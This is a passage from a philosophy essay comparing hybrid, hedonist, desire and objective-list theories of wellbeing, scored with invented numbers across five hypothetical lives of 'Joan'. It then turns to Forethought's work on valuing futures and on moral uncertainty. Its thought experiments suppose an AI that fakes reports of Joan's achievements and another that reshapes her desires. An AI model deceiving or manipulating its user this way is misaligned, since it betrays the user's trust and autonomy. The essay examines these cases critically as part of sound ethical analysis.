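In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard sets out the form that most later proposals share, which he calls the joint necessity model. On this model, something is part of your wellbeing if and only if, and because, it is objectively good and you engage with it in the right way.

A hybrid theory differs from a list theory that includes pleasure. The list theory counts friendship and pleasure as separate goods, so if Joan's lunch bored her, she would lose the pleasure but keep the good of friendship. On the hybrid theory, she would lose both. Pleasure in worthless things adds something to a life on the list theory but nothing on the hybrid theory.

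Philosophers disagree about what kind of engagement the theory should require. Shelly Kagan and Robert Adams require enjoyment. Kagan proposes that a person is well off exactly when her life contains objective goods and she enjoys having them. Adams imagines someone who swims the English Channel and is cold, tired and anxious for most of the crossing. Adams still counts the swim as something she enjoys in her life if she savours it afterwards. Striving Joan's bad nights at her desk could count in the same way, although Woodard notes that we might hesitate if decades separated the work from the enjoyment.

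For Joseph Raz and Richard Kraut, the engagement is closer to wanting. Raz holds that people do well by succeeding in worthwhile goals, such as long-term projects, relationships and ambitions. He adds that they gain nothing merely from a goal being achieved without their own efforts. A desire theorist counts every want the AI fulfils as a benefit to Joan, but Raz would ask how much of each result was her doing. She pays for the river clean-up, so a little of that success is hers. The AI found Ada, but only Joan can keep up the friendship. The faultless second chapter adds nothing to her wellbeing. Raz calls success in worthwhile goals the major determinant of wellbeing, but he also counts biological needs, so having her disc repaired by a machine can still benefit Joan.

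Kraut says that a good life requires a person to love something worth loving and to be related to it in the right way. He argues against simple desire theories with the example of a man who wants to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. The man spends his winters doing this, and hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to reach the icicles on tall buildings. Woodard adds that he gets no pleasure from it. The man isn't mistaken about icicles, so better information wouldn't change his mind, but Kraut thinks that satisfying this desire doesn't benefit him. An AI could send out drones and clear every roof in the city overnight. This would benefit the man greatly on Parfit's sum of desires, but not at all on Kraut's view.

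### Multiplying instead of adding

A simple way to require both conditions is to multiply:

wellbeing = (pleasure ÷ 10) × average of knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy

| Life | Pleasure ÷ 10 | Average of the four goods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.245 |
| Deceived | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Reshaped | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Striving | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.39 |
| Bliss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

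The lives rank in the same order as on the additive list with equal weights, but the bliss life now scores zero. Raising the ceiling on pleasure from 10 to 100 wouldn't help it, because multiplying its score by ten still gives zero.

That result does not always hold. Suppose the ceiling is 100, and an AI makes Joan ecstatic about one small piece of real knowledge, so that her four goods average 0.05. The formula gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which puts her ahead of the striving life. To avoid this, a hybrid theorist would have to say that enjoyment counts only up to the amount its object deserves.

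The formula is also crude because it multiplies two lifetime averages, regardless of which things Joan enjoys. Suppose half her days are full of worthwhile things and the rest have none, and she intensely enjoys half her days and feels nothing on the others. She is doing rather well if she enjoys the worthwhile days, but if she enjoys only the empty ones, she never enjoys anything good. The formula gives 0.25 in both cases, whereas scoring each day separately and averaging the results would give 0.5 in the first and zero in the second. Much of Joan's pleasure on Tuesday came from coffee and from a companion that isn't a friend, so 0.245 is probably too high for the served life.

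### When an AI improves what people enjoy

A hybrid theorist doesn't object to satisfaction itself. With her pleasure at 7, Joan needs her four goods to average only about 0.55 to match the striving life. Spending her mornings writing would raise her achievement to 0.5, her autonomy to 0.7, and her score to 0.35. If the AI also taught her things instead of just answering her questions, and her knowledge rose from 0.4 to 0.7, her score would reach 0.40. If she enjoyed the writing and the lessons, she would then be slightly better off than striving Joan, and she would still have a healthy back and get most of what she asked for.

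An AI could also change how much people enjoy their activities without changing the activities themselves. If striving Joan's pleasure in her work and friends rose from 5 to 7, her score would rise to 0.54. Even if the change cut her autonomy to 0.1, as in the reshaped life, she would score 0.42, still more than before. So under this theory, an AI that reshapes people can still leave them better off, depending mostly on whether they end up enjoying better or worse things. Anyone who objects to the interference itself will think the penalty for lost autonomy is too small.

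Kagan does require a proper connection between the pleasure and the good, which plausibly means that the good must cause the pleasure. If the AI stimulated Joan's brain to give her pleasure whenever she opened *King Lear*, she wouldn't be enjoying the play, but she might be if the AI helped her understand what the Fool is saying to the king.

A hybrid theory that favours better things can imply that a person benefits more from what she enjoys less. Heathwood raised this objection with a case that Woodard discusses. You want to thank a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis. Suppose that Davis's music is much worthier of enjoyment. If her enjoyment would be 9 for Madonna and 3 for Davis, and the music's worth is 0.3 and 1, multiplying enjoyment by worth gives 2.7 and 3.0. By this formula, you would do more for your friend by sending her to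 Davis, which Heathwood thinks is wrong and not how people reward their friends. Woodard replies that only some hybrids imply this. Others give priority to how much she enjoys the evening, and even the simple formula favours Madonna if her enjoyment of Davis falls to 2. But an AI that followed the formula would sometimes book the concert its user liked less, and if the formula were correct, it could truthfully tell her that this was for her own good.

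### Whether half is worth nothing

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker objects that a pleasure can do a person some good without being connected to anything worthwhile. He imagines that Ajay, who has had some success in worthwhile goals, discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed. Surely Ajay is now a little better off. Raz had anticipated such cases. He says that if he happens to see a pretty rose and enjoys it, his life is no better for it, but that things are different for a flower lover, who makes room in her life for such pleasures. Hooker agrees that the rose means more to the flower lover but still thinks everyone who enjoys it gains something. He seems right, and Joan's morning coffee is probably good for her even if she has never thought of herself as a coffee lover.

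The opposite objection is that a good can benefit someone who doesn't enjoy it. Alexander Sarch imagines a person who can't feel pleasure or pain but pursues and achieves many remarkable things. It is hard to believe that this life is no better than an equally joyless one spent watching paint dry.

Woodard reports three replies. A hybrid theorist can simply deny that an unenjoyed achievement benefits anyone. Hedonists deny it too, and few people treat that as a decisive objection to hedonism. Kagan prefers to explain away the intuition that the achiever benefits, by distinguishing how well someone's life is going from how well off that person is. The joyless achiever's life may be going well although she isn't well off. But the objector can insist that the intuition was about wellbeing all along.

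The last reply is that the difficult cases rarely arise. Adams suggests that in enjoying physical pleasure people normally enjoy healthy life, which is an excellence, and Kagan suggests that every sensory pleasure might be enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. This would account for Ajay's drink, but not for the pleasure someone takes in counting grains of sand. It would also give the bliss life some wellbeing. If a good body became a fifth good and Joan had it in full, the bliss life would score 0.2, compared with 0.34 for the served life and 0.41 for the striving life.

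### Two objective goods

In *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, Hurka (2019) argues that hybrid theories don't really combine something subjective with something objective. If you read poetry that bores you while enjoying a piece of chocolate, you have a good and a pleasure at the same time, but not the combination that hybrid theorists value. For that, you have to enjoy the poetry for its own sake, not because reading it may impress someone. The pleasure therefore matters because it fits its object. Whether an attitude is fitting doesn't depend on whether you like having it. Shame at your own malice, for example, is fitting although it hurts. Hurka regards fitting attitudes as a form of virtue, which is often included on objective lists, so the most plausible version of the theory combines two objective goods.

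Hurka thinks this dispute affects what each half is worth alone, so it isn't only about labels. He imagines that Tiger Woods plays golf only for money and would count blades of grass if that paid better. Woods has plenty of other pleasures and enjoys walking down the fairways in the sun, but he takes no pleasure in the golf itself. A strict hybrid theorist has to say that Woods is no better off than if he counted grass for the same money. Hurka's example for the other half is Aristotle, who may have taken great pleasure in what he wrongly believed was knowledge of the laws of motion. The pleasure was a fitting response to the knowledge he thought he had, and Hurka thinks it was worth a good deal even though he was wrong. Deceived Joan's pleasure in Ada's letters is similar, because she values a friendship for the right reasons but most of it doesn't exist.

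If each half has substantial value alone, that is enough to explain why having both is better than having one, even if the combination adds no extra value. The additive list might then be right. Hurka doesn't conclude that it is, and allows that some hybrid theory may be true.

His golfer example is difficult to answer and makes the strict theory hard to believe. His point about labels is a weaker objection, because people turned to hybrids out of doubt that anything could benefit someone who was indifferent to it. A theory that requires enjoyment addresses that doubt, whether philosophers classify the enjoyment as a feeling or as a virtue.

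### People who lack the desire

On a hybrid theory that requires desire, someone who doesn't want friends gains nothing from having them. List theorists find this implausible. Lauinger (2013), in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, replies that such people are very rare, because nearly everyone has standing, usually unnoticed desires for basic goods such as friendship, health, knowledge and accomplishment. For example, if a man takes the subway to look at paintings and later flies somewhere to look at mountains, a general desire to experience beauty explains both trips better than coincidence does. A general desire like this meets the theory's requirement, so a song can benefit someone who didn't know it existed.

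People who seem to lack one of these desires usually have it, but something else holds them back. A recluse may want friends but dread being hurt, and a depressed student may want to succeed but be convinced that he will fail. Lauinger allows for exceptions, and believes that some severely autistic people have no appreciable desire for friendship. But he thinks they also can't take part in friendship, and that nobody can benefit from a good they can't take part in. His evidence is mainly a description of how autistic children behave, which is a weak basis for conclusions about what they want or could do. He warns against a similar inference in the case of the recluse.

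An AI that edits desires could produce a person whom neither part of this reply covers. Reshaped Joan may not be such a person, because she has lost her wish to write a novel but may still want to accomplish things in general. Suppose the AI removed that general desire too. She would still be able to write a good book, so Lauinger couldn't say that achievement was beyond her. But on his theory, as on a desire theory, achievement would no longer be part of her good. He sets aside cases that we have no good evidence could happen in a world like ours. That rule is reasonable for most purposes, but it makes his defence much less useful for judging what an AI that can change people's desires should do.

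### Looser combinations

Woodard suggests that hybrid theorists don't need to require both conditions. In his view, what distinguishes a hybrid is that the contribution of one factor depends on the other, and this can be true even if each contributes something alone. If p is pleasure divided by 10 and g is the average of the four goods, one simple version is:

wellbeing = p(1 + g) + g(1 + p) = p + g + 2pg

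On this view, Joan gains something from enjoying worthless things and from having goods she doesn't enjoy, but pleasure and goods each count for more when she has more of the other.

Van Weelden (2017) goes further in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, arguing that something is good for a person if she cares about it enough and in the right way, or if it has the right kind of value whatever her attitude to it, or both. This roughly corresponds to p + g, except that by caring he means wanting, and he counts pleasure among the things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

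| Life | Each amplifies the other | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Served | 1.54 | 1.05 |
| Deceived | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| Reshaped | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| Striving | 2.05 | 1.28 |
| Bliss | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When each factor amplifies the other, the order of the lives stays the same, but the gaps shrink. The served life scores about three-quarters as high as the striving life, up from 63 per cent under the strict formula, and the bliss life scores about half as high. When either factor is enough on its own, the bliss life scores higher than the deceived and reshaped lives and almost as high as the served one. That formula, p + g, is the additive list with pleasure counting four times as much as each of the other goods, and by Woodard's test it isn't a hybrid.

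Van Weelden adds to the list the explanation that some things are good for Joan because she cares about them, while others are good for her whether or not she does. He counts only desires that are stable, lasting and part of how a person sees herself, which should exclude the cravings of Parfit's addict. But he doesn't restrict what the desires are for. The icicle fanatic, who organises every winter around his project, would presumably meet these conditions, so anyone who accepts this view has to give up Kraut's verdict. Van Weelden also doubts that any general principle can weigh these goods against each other, so he would probably reject every formula used here.

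The amplifying version seems the most plausible of the three. It implies that Ajay gains from his drink and Woods from his golf, and it fits Parfit's thought that enjoying something good is worth more than the enjoyment and the good are separately. Its weakness is that pleasure counts even when it is about nothing. With the ceiling at 100, the bliss life would score 10, far ahead of everything else. The strict theory avoids this result only because it implies that Ajay gains nothing from his drink.

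Jennifer Hawkins has proposed a hybrid that limits pleasure in another way, by combining how a person feels with what she would prefer if she were informed. As Woodard describes it, misery past a certain point distorts people's judgements about their own lives, as when a depressed person thinks everything in her life is worthless. For someone that miserable, improving how she feels matters more, but otherwise her informed preferences take priority. Joan is far from that miserable in all five of her lives, so if an informed Joan preferred to strive, even a tenfold increase in her bliss wouldn't make the bliss life better for her than the striving life.

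## Where the verdicts diverge and how much value is lost

The table scores the five lives under the simplest version of each of the four kinds of theory: Bentham's sum of pleasure, Parfit's sum of desires, the list with equal weights, and the strict hybrid, which multiplies pleasure by the average of the other four goods. The percentages give each score as a share of the highest in its column.

| Life | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list | Hybrid |
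|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 560 (70%) | 24 (40%) | 2.1 (58%) | 0.245 (63%) |
| Deceived | 560 (70%) | −6 (−10%) | 1.5 (42%) | 0.14 (36%) |
| Reshaped | 560 (70%) | 60 (100%) | 1.7 (47%) | 0.175 (45%) |
| Striving | 400 (50%) | 26 (43%) | 3.6 (100%) | 0.39 (100%) |
| Bliss | 800 (100%) | 10 (17%) | 1.0 (28%) | 0 (0%) |

The percentages in a row can't be compared with each other. Served Joan reaches 70 per cent of the best score under hedonism and 40 per cent under desire satisfaction, but this doesn't show that she loses more if desire theory is true, because points of pleasure and points of fulfilled desire have no common unit. The percentages also depend on which lives are in the table. Without the reshaped life, the best score under desire satisfaction would be 26, and the served life's share would rise from 40 to 92 per cent with no change in Joan's life.

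### What the choice of theory decides

Whether the served life is better than the striving life depends on the theory. A hedonist puts the served life well ahead, list and hybrid theorists put it well behind, and a desire theorist rates the two almost equally. Only the hedonist thinks Joan should give up what she has for the bliss life. A desire theorist who uses Parfit's sum thinks that reshaping Joan's life more than doubles her wellbeing, a hedonist thinks it makes no difference, and a list theorist thinks it does her moderate harm.

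The choice of theory matters much less for deception. The deceived life scores below the served life under three of the theories and the same under hedonism. It also never scores above the reshaped life. So a designer who doesn't know which theory is true has no reason to let an AI fake a result that it could deliver with the same resources. If faking takes fewer resources, a hedonist might still want to fake the result and use the rest to produce more pleasure.

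The served life doesn't come first in any column, so every theorist can say that Joan's life falls short. But they disagree about how to improve it. The hedonist would move her to the bliss life, while list and hybrid theorists would move her to the striving life, and each side ranks the other's choice last.

### Facts that flip a verdict

People who share a theory could still disagree about Joan, because the verdict also depends on facts about her life, such as whether her satisfactions are real. On Parfit's sum, her total falls from 24 to −6 if three reports are false, so a desire theorist has to find out about the river before saying whether her life is good.

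The verdict also depends on where Joan's wants came from. If a desire theorist counts only the wants she had before the AI changed her, the reshaped life's score falls from 60 to 24, so it no longer scores higher than the served life.

How much Joan does unaided also matters. Suppose she keeps the AI but spends her mornings writing, and the novel turns out well. One of her two strongest wants is now fulfilled, which raises her desire score from 24 to 40, above the striving life's score. Her list and hybrid scores also rise, to 2.7 and 0.35. A hedonist objects only if the mornings are less pleasant than what they replace. If they lower her lifetime average from 7 to 6.5, she loses 40 points out of 560.

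Finally, the size of the loss depends on which alternative the critic has in mind. A list theorist finds a large loss when comparing Joan's life with the striving life and none when comparing it with bliss. The alternative also has to be one that Joan could actually get, and the striving life is by definition one in which she succeeds. If she strives but the novel is bad and her partner leaves, both of her strongest wants go unmet. Each failure lowers her desire score by 16, so it falls from 26 to −6, the same as in the deceived life. If we assume for simplicity that both things work out or neither does, striving gives a higher average desire score than being served only when the chance of success is above about 94 per cent. A list theorist would worry less about failure, because Joan would still have learned a great deal and run her own life.

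### Measuring a future by a gamble

If nearly everyone comes to live as Joan does, the same questions arise about the whole future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought measure how good a future is by comparing it with a gamble. Winning brings a "best feasible future", which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Losing brings human extinction. The value of a future F is the chance of winning at which the gamble and F are equally good:

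v(F) = p, if F is as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction

Extinction therefore has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They call a future mostly great if its value is over 0.5, and near-best, or a "eutopia", if it is over 0.9.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets a demanding standard for eutopia. Its example of a future that sounds ideal is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people are free to do almost anything that harms nobody, war has ended, and nature has recovered. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their intuitions strongly favour having this for certain over a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. They think those intuitions are mistaken, which implies that common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.1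 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1.

They don't conclude that anyone should take such a gamble. According to a note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, someone can hope for the riskier prospect because it is more valuable and still think it very wrong to impose that risk on others. In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse adds that all the joy and discovery in a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one would still be real.

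The same method gives a meaning to the percentages in Joan's table. If expected pleasure is the right guide to gambles, a hedonist who gives the served life 70 per cent must value it the same as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of lifelong bliss and a 30 per cent chance of a life with no net pleasure. Many people would refuse that gamble even at much better odds. They may be averse to risk, or may not believe that bliss is so much better than Joan's life.

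### Agreement now and divergence later

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists agree about most practical choices today only because the goods they value usually occur together. Forethought suggests they also agree because a theory becomes popular only if it fits people's intuitions about familiar cases, and those intuitions are fairly uniform. But theories that agree about familiar cases can still disagree radically about unfamiliar ones.

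Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, describes how the theories might stop agreeing. Once everyone has the instrumentally useful goods, such as health and wealth, improving lives further means supplying whatever is good in itself. A life optimised further and further for pleasure may turn into undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer desires to satisfy. Past some point, each improvement by a hedonist's standards might make the life worse by a desire theorist's. The essay compares this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

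A civilisation that acted on the wrong theory could therefore lose a great deal. Forethought suggests that, if a list theory is right, a future full of "happiness machines", blissful but without meaningful autonomy or growth, could lose almost everything of value. The size of the loss depends on how much weight each good on the list gets. With equal weights, a population living the bliss life has 28 per cent of the value that a striving population would have. That falls to 3 per cent if pleasure counts a tenth as much as each of the other goods, and to zero on a strict hybrid theory.

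For a hedonist, the striving future is the wasteful one, especially if happiness machines need few resources. If the resources that support one striving person could run ten machines, the striving future achieves 400 out of a possible 8,000, or 5 per cent.

Settling on one theory might not be enough to avoid such losses. Forethought points out that two people who both accept classical utilitarianism would still need to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Choosing between Feldman's account of pleasure and Bentham's could matter as much to such a civilisation as choosing between hedonism and an objective list theory.

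### Multiplying or adding

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose a model of how a future can go wrong in one respect and lose most of its value. They treat its value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so with N independent factors, the expected value of the future is 0.5 to the power of N. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03.

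A future can score well on most factors and still be worth very little if those factors multiply. In one of Forethought's examples, the six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021 because one factor is 0.03.

The results are very different if a future's value is the average of the factors.

| Five independent factors | Multiplied | Averaged |
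|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Chance of a mostly great future | 0.6% | 62% |

The essay's figure of 0.48 for the best feasible future under multiplication is the 99.9th percentile, but its definition uses the 99.99th. Either way, the average future achieves only a small fraction of what is possible. The two columns use the same factors, so the whole difference between them comes from how the factors are combined.

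Among theories of wellbeing, only the strict hybrid multiplies one component of wellbeing by another. Hedonists add up pleasures, and desire theorists add up satisfied desires. Most list theorists treat the goods as separate, so someone with no autonomy still benefits from her friends. The version of the hybrid on which pleasure and the other goods amplify each other falls between adding and multiplying, because a zero in one leaves the other with some value.

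MacAskill and Moorhouse mention two kinds of view that would justify multiplying. One is total utilitarianism, on which the value of a future is roughly the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing, whatever wellbeing consists in. An enormous population is therefore worth almost nothing if its members barely benefit from being alive. The other kind treats goods such as happiness and autonomy as complementary, as a hybrid theorist does.

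They also offer an analogy with individual lives. Someone whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to an average person than to someone whose life goes equally well without that problem. That is plausible, but we don't need multiplication to explain it. Chronic pain hurts for hours every day and makes work and friendship harder, so even an additive score would be much lower.

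If all five factors in the model rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6, or about 0.17, without any one factor being better on average, as Moorhouse points out in the comments on the MacAskill and Moorhouse summary. This possibility deserves some weight, because a wiser society might get many things right at once. The model also can't represent a future worse than extinction. If factors could be negative, two terrible ones would multiply to give a positive number. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse accepts that the series leaves out futures worse than extinction, and says this was to keep the argument focused.

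The most useful published criticism is Carl Shulman's comment on the same summary. He argues that if value is the product of many factors, people who improve one will still get many others wrong and the result will still be an extreme failure, so there is more to gain by protecting a future that would otherwise go right. MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors. With five factors at 0.5, perfecting one raises the value from 0.03 to 0.06, which is a real gain. With a hundred, the value also doubles but stays near zero, at about 10⁻³⁰. The model therefore supports working on a single neglected problem only if there are few factors, but the essay lists many possible mistakes.

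A participant in the discussion thread accepts that the best futures are a narrow target but questions whether to aim at it. Since people will probably miss, the participant suggests it might be better to look for reliable improvements on today's society. Joan's case gives this some support, because everyone except the hedonist can recommend that she spend her mornings writing, even if they don't know what the best possible life would be.

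### Backing a theory or spreading the bets

Suppose someone has to decide which life an AI should make available and is 40 per cent confident in the objective list, 30 per cent in hedonism and 30 per cent in desire satisfaction. The simplest policy, which philosophers call "My Favourite Theory", is to follow the theory they think most likely, which here means choosing the striving life.

Relying on the favourite theory alone ignores how much is at stake if another theory is true, and the others are together more likely than the favourite. The verdict also depends on how we count theories. Hooker and Fletcher propose different lists of goods. If we treat these as two theories, each with a 20 per cent chance of being true, the list theory is no longer the favourite and the verdict no longer supports the striving life, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

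MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue against that policy and hold that, whenever theories can be compared, people should weight what each one recommends by how likely that theory is to be true. The difficulty is making the theories comparable, which the next table does in two ways. The middle column weights the percentages from the first table. The last column sets each theory's worst life at 0 and its best at 1 before weighting.

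| Life | Share of best score | Position between worst and best |
|---|---|---|
| Served | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Deceived | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Reshaped | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Striving | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Bliss | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The reshaped life ranks first in one column and the striving life in the other. The credences and scores are the same in both columns, so whether the AI should change what Joan wants depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

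One could instead compare two theories using something they both value. Hedonists and list theorists both think pleasure is good, so suppose a point of average pleasure is worth 0.1 on either theory. The bliss life is then worth 1.0 on both, while the striving life is worth 0.5 if hedonism is true and 3.6 if the list is. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of hedonism and 20 per cent sure of the list should value striving at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 1.12. She should therefore choose it over bliss, although she is four times as confident in hedonism, on which striving ranks last. The same choice follows whenever her confidence in the list is above about 16 per cent.

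This scale has a better justification than the other two because it rests on a value that both theories share. But it gives the most influence to whichever theory has the most goods, and adding a sixth good to the list would increase that influence. Desire theory is also harder to include, since it isn't clear how many points of fulfilled desire are worth one point of pleasure.

Forethought runs into the same problem when it considers moral uncertainty across three utilitarian views about how much value a future can contain. The first sets no limits, the second limits both good and bad, and the third limits only the good. On the first view, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future, because that utopia is so small. On the other two, it is worth 0.8. With equal credence in each view, the average is 0.53.

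That calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this assumption because it makes the weights depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the assumption were right, people considering a choice with effects of a known size should then have cut the weight they gave the view without limits to less than a billionth of what it had been, which is absurd.

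The percentages in Joan's table have the same defect. If someone discovered that bliss could be ten times as intense, the gap between the served and striving lives under hedonism would shrink from 20 percentage points to 2. Hedonism would then count for a tenth as much in choosing between those two lives, even though neither life had changed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use two imaginary policies to show how much the scale matters. A cautious one gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of eutopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A bold one gives a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If extinction and the best future are equally far apart on every view, the cautious policy wins easily. If each view's values have the same statistical spread, it wins narrowly. If we match the views wherever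 they seem to agree, for instance about how bad suffering is, the bold policy wins by a wide margin. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no firm conclusion about which method is right.

### Lives that score fairly well on every theory

The scale matters less if some option does well on every theory. Suppose served Joan spends her mornings writing, the novel is good, and the AI teaches her instead of just answering her questions. If her pleasure stays at 7, she scores 560 under hedonism, 40 on the sum of desires and 3.0 on the list, which are 70, 67 and 83 per cent of the best scores in the first table. Her hybrid score of 0.40 is higher than any there. With the same credences, this mixed life comes first on both scales, at 0.74 and 0.64. It still comes first, narrowly, if the work lowers her average pleasure to 6.

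Forethought suggests something similar for whole societies. Hedonists who care about bliss and list theorists who care about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Otherwise they could divide the resources, so that half the population lives the bliss life and half the striving life. This split achieves 75 per cent of the best result for the hedonist and 64 per cent for the list theorist, while a population living Joan's mixed life achieves 70 and 83 per cent respectively.

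Mixing works less well if bliss can be far more intense than the first table assumes. With the ceiling at 100 instead of 10, the mixed life achieves only 7 per cent of the value a hedonist could have, while dividing the population still achieves just over half. Forethought likewise concludes that when each side wants resources used in one very particular way, a compromise is unlikely to do much better than letting each side keep its own share.

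How much an AI should mix goods depends partly on how much it can increase any one of them. At present, for someone like Joan, mixing looks clearly better because it requires little of anyone and doesn't rely on a scale that nobody can justify. But it does rely on her novel being good, which the AI can't arrange.

### The theories as parts of one whole

Laukkonen and colleagues would avoid choosing between the theories. They think AI that supports flourishing should treat what each theory values as interacting parts of one whole, and help people into a "virtuous cycle" that runs from virtue to happiness.

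One objection is that the proposal describes how the goods cause one another, while the theories disagree about which goods are good in themselves. A hedonist can agree that virtue leads to achievement and achievement to happiness, and still hold that only happiness is good in itself. The causal link also fails when an AI hands Joan a faultless chapter, because she gets the pleasure without the achievement, and the proposal gives no guidance on whether that matters.

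Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions of flourishing don't reliably align and that people trade them off differently. They also say that when values are fundamentally opposed, designing an AI requires a choice about values, not just optimisation. This is hard to reconcile with their declining to choose between the theories. They want users and communities to decide what the AI should aim for. That answers the worry about who decides, but it doesn't settle what would be good for them, because reshaped Joan would choose the life she has.

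Their proposal is more useful for judging today's systems, which can't yet separate the goods so completely. They suggest measuring whether an AI helps a person finish a task while also building the skills to do it alone. By that measure, giving Joan notes on her second chapter would have been better than giving her a new chapter. Most theorists could agree, though a hedonist's answer would depend on whether she enjoyed the work.

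### Value that is not good for anyone

Every score so far measures how well someone's life goes. Welfarism is the view that nothing else affects how good an outcome is. Suppose AI systems generate the power for everyone's requests by flooding a beautiful valley that no person or sentient animal will ever visit or miss. No one's life is worse in any column of the first table. A desire theorist who counts desires about anything at all could object if somebody wanted the valley left alone, but other welfarists must say that nothing was lost.

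MacAskill raises the same question about variety in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). Imagine a world called Variety, in which a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives. In another world, Homogeneity, there are just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life. Most theories of how to compare populations imply that Homogeneity is better, and the argument takes only two steps:

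1. Raise everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person. Some people are better off and nobody is worse off, so this is an improvement.
2. Everyone is now exactly as well off as everyone in Homogeneity. If only levels of wellbeing matter, the two worlds are equally good, so Homogeneity is better than the original Variety.

This argument applies whether wellbeing is pleasure, satisfied desire or a list of goods. MacAskill finds its conclusion hard to believe and rejects the assumption that only levels of wellbeing matter. He proposes instead that each additional life or experience adds less value to the world if many similar ones already exist. A second copy of a blissful life would still add nearly as much value as the first, but the total value of the copies would approach a limit as their number grew.

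His strongest argument for this is about choices within a single life. Given an extremely long life, most people would want many kinds of wonderful experience rather than the best moment repeated, even if they could never get bored. He argues that if variety is worth having within a life, it is probably worth having across lives. But a varied life may be better for the person who lives it, which a welfarist can accept. Nobody lives all the lives in Variety, however, so nobody enjoys the contrast between them.

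The philosopher Elliott Thornley similarly objected that "no one benefits from this variety," and *The Reified Referent* quotes and defends his objection. In a follow-up post to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about anyone's wellbeing. He adds that rejecting all such claims would also mean denying that nature, art or knowledge has any value apart from its benefits to people. That is a fair reply to someone who would mourn the valley, but a consistent welfarist will accept that these things have no such value.

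Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a different objection. It agrees that a varied future is better, but says variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, as Mill argued in *On Liberty*. On this view, no theorist can work out the best future in advance, since the people whose experience would settle the question have not yet lived. This is a good reason to distrust precise scores for distant futures, including invented ones like Joan's. It leaves open whether variety would still matter once there was nothing left to discover.

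If variety matters in itself, a world of people like Joan could lose value without anyone having grounds for complaint. MacAskill imagines many beings who each look for the best life for themselves and all settle on much the same one. He suggests that variety might be a "moral public good", something they would all prefer to have but none can produce alone. They could agree to live in different ways, although some would then have slightly worse lives. An AI that only grants each person's requests for her own life would not bring about that agreement.
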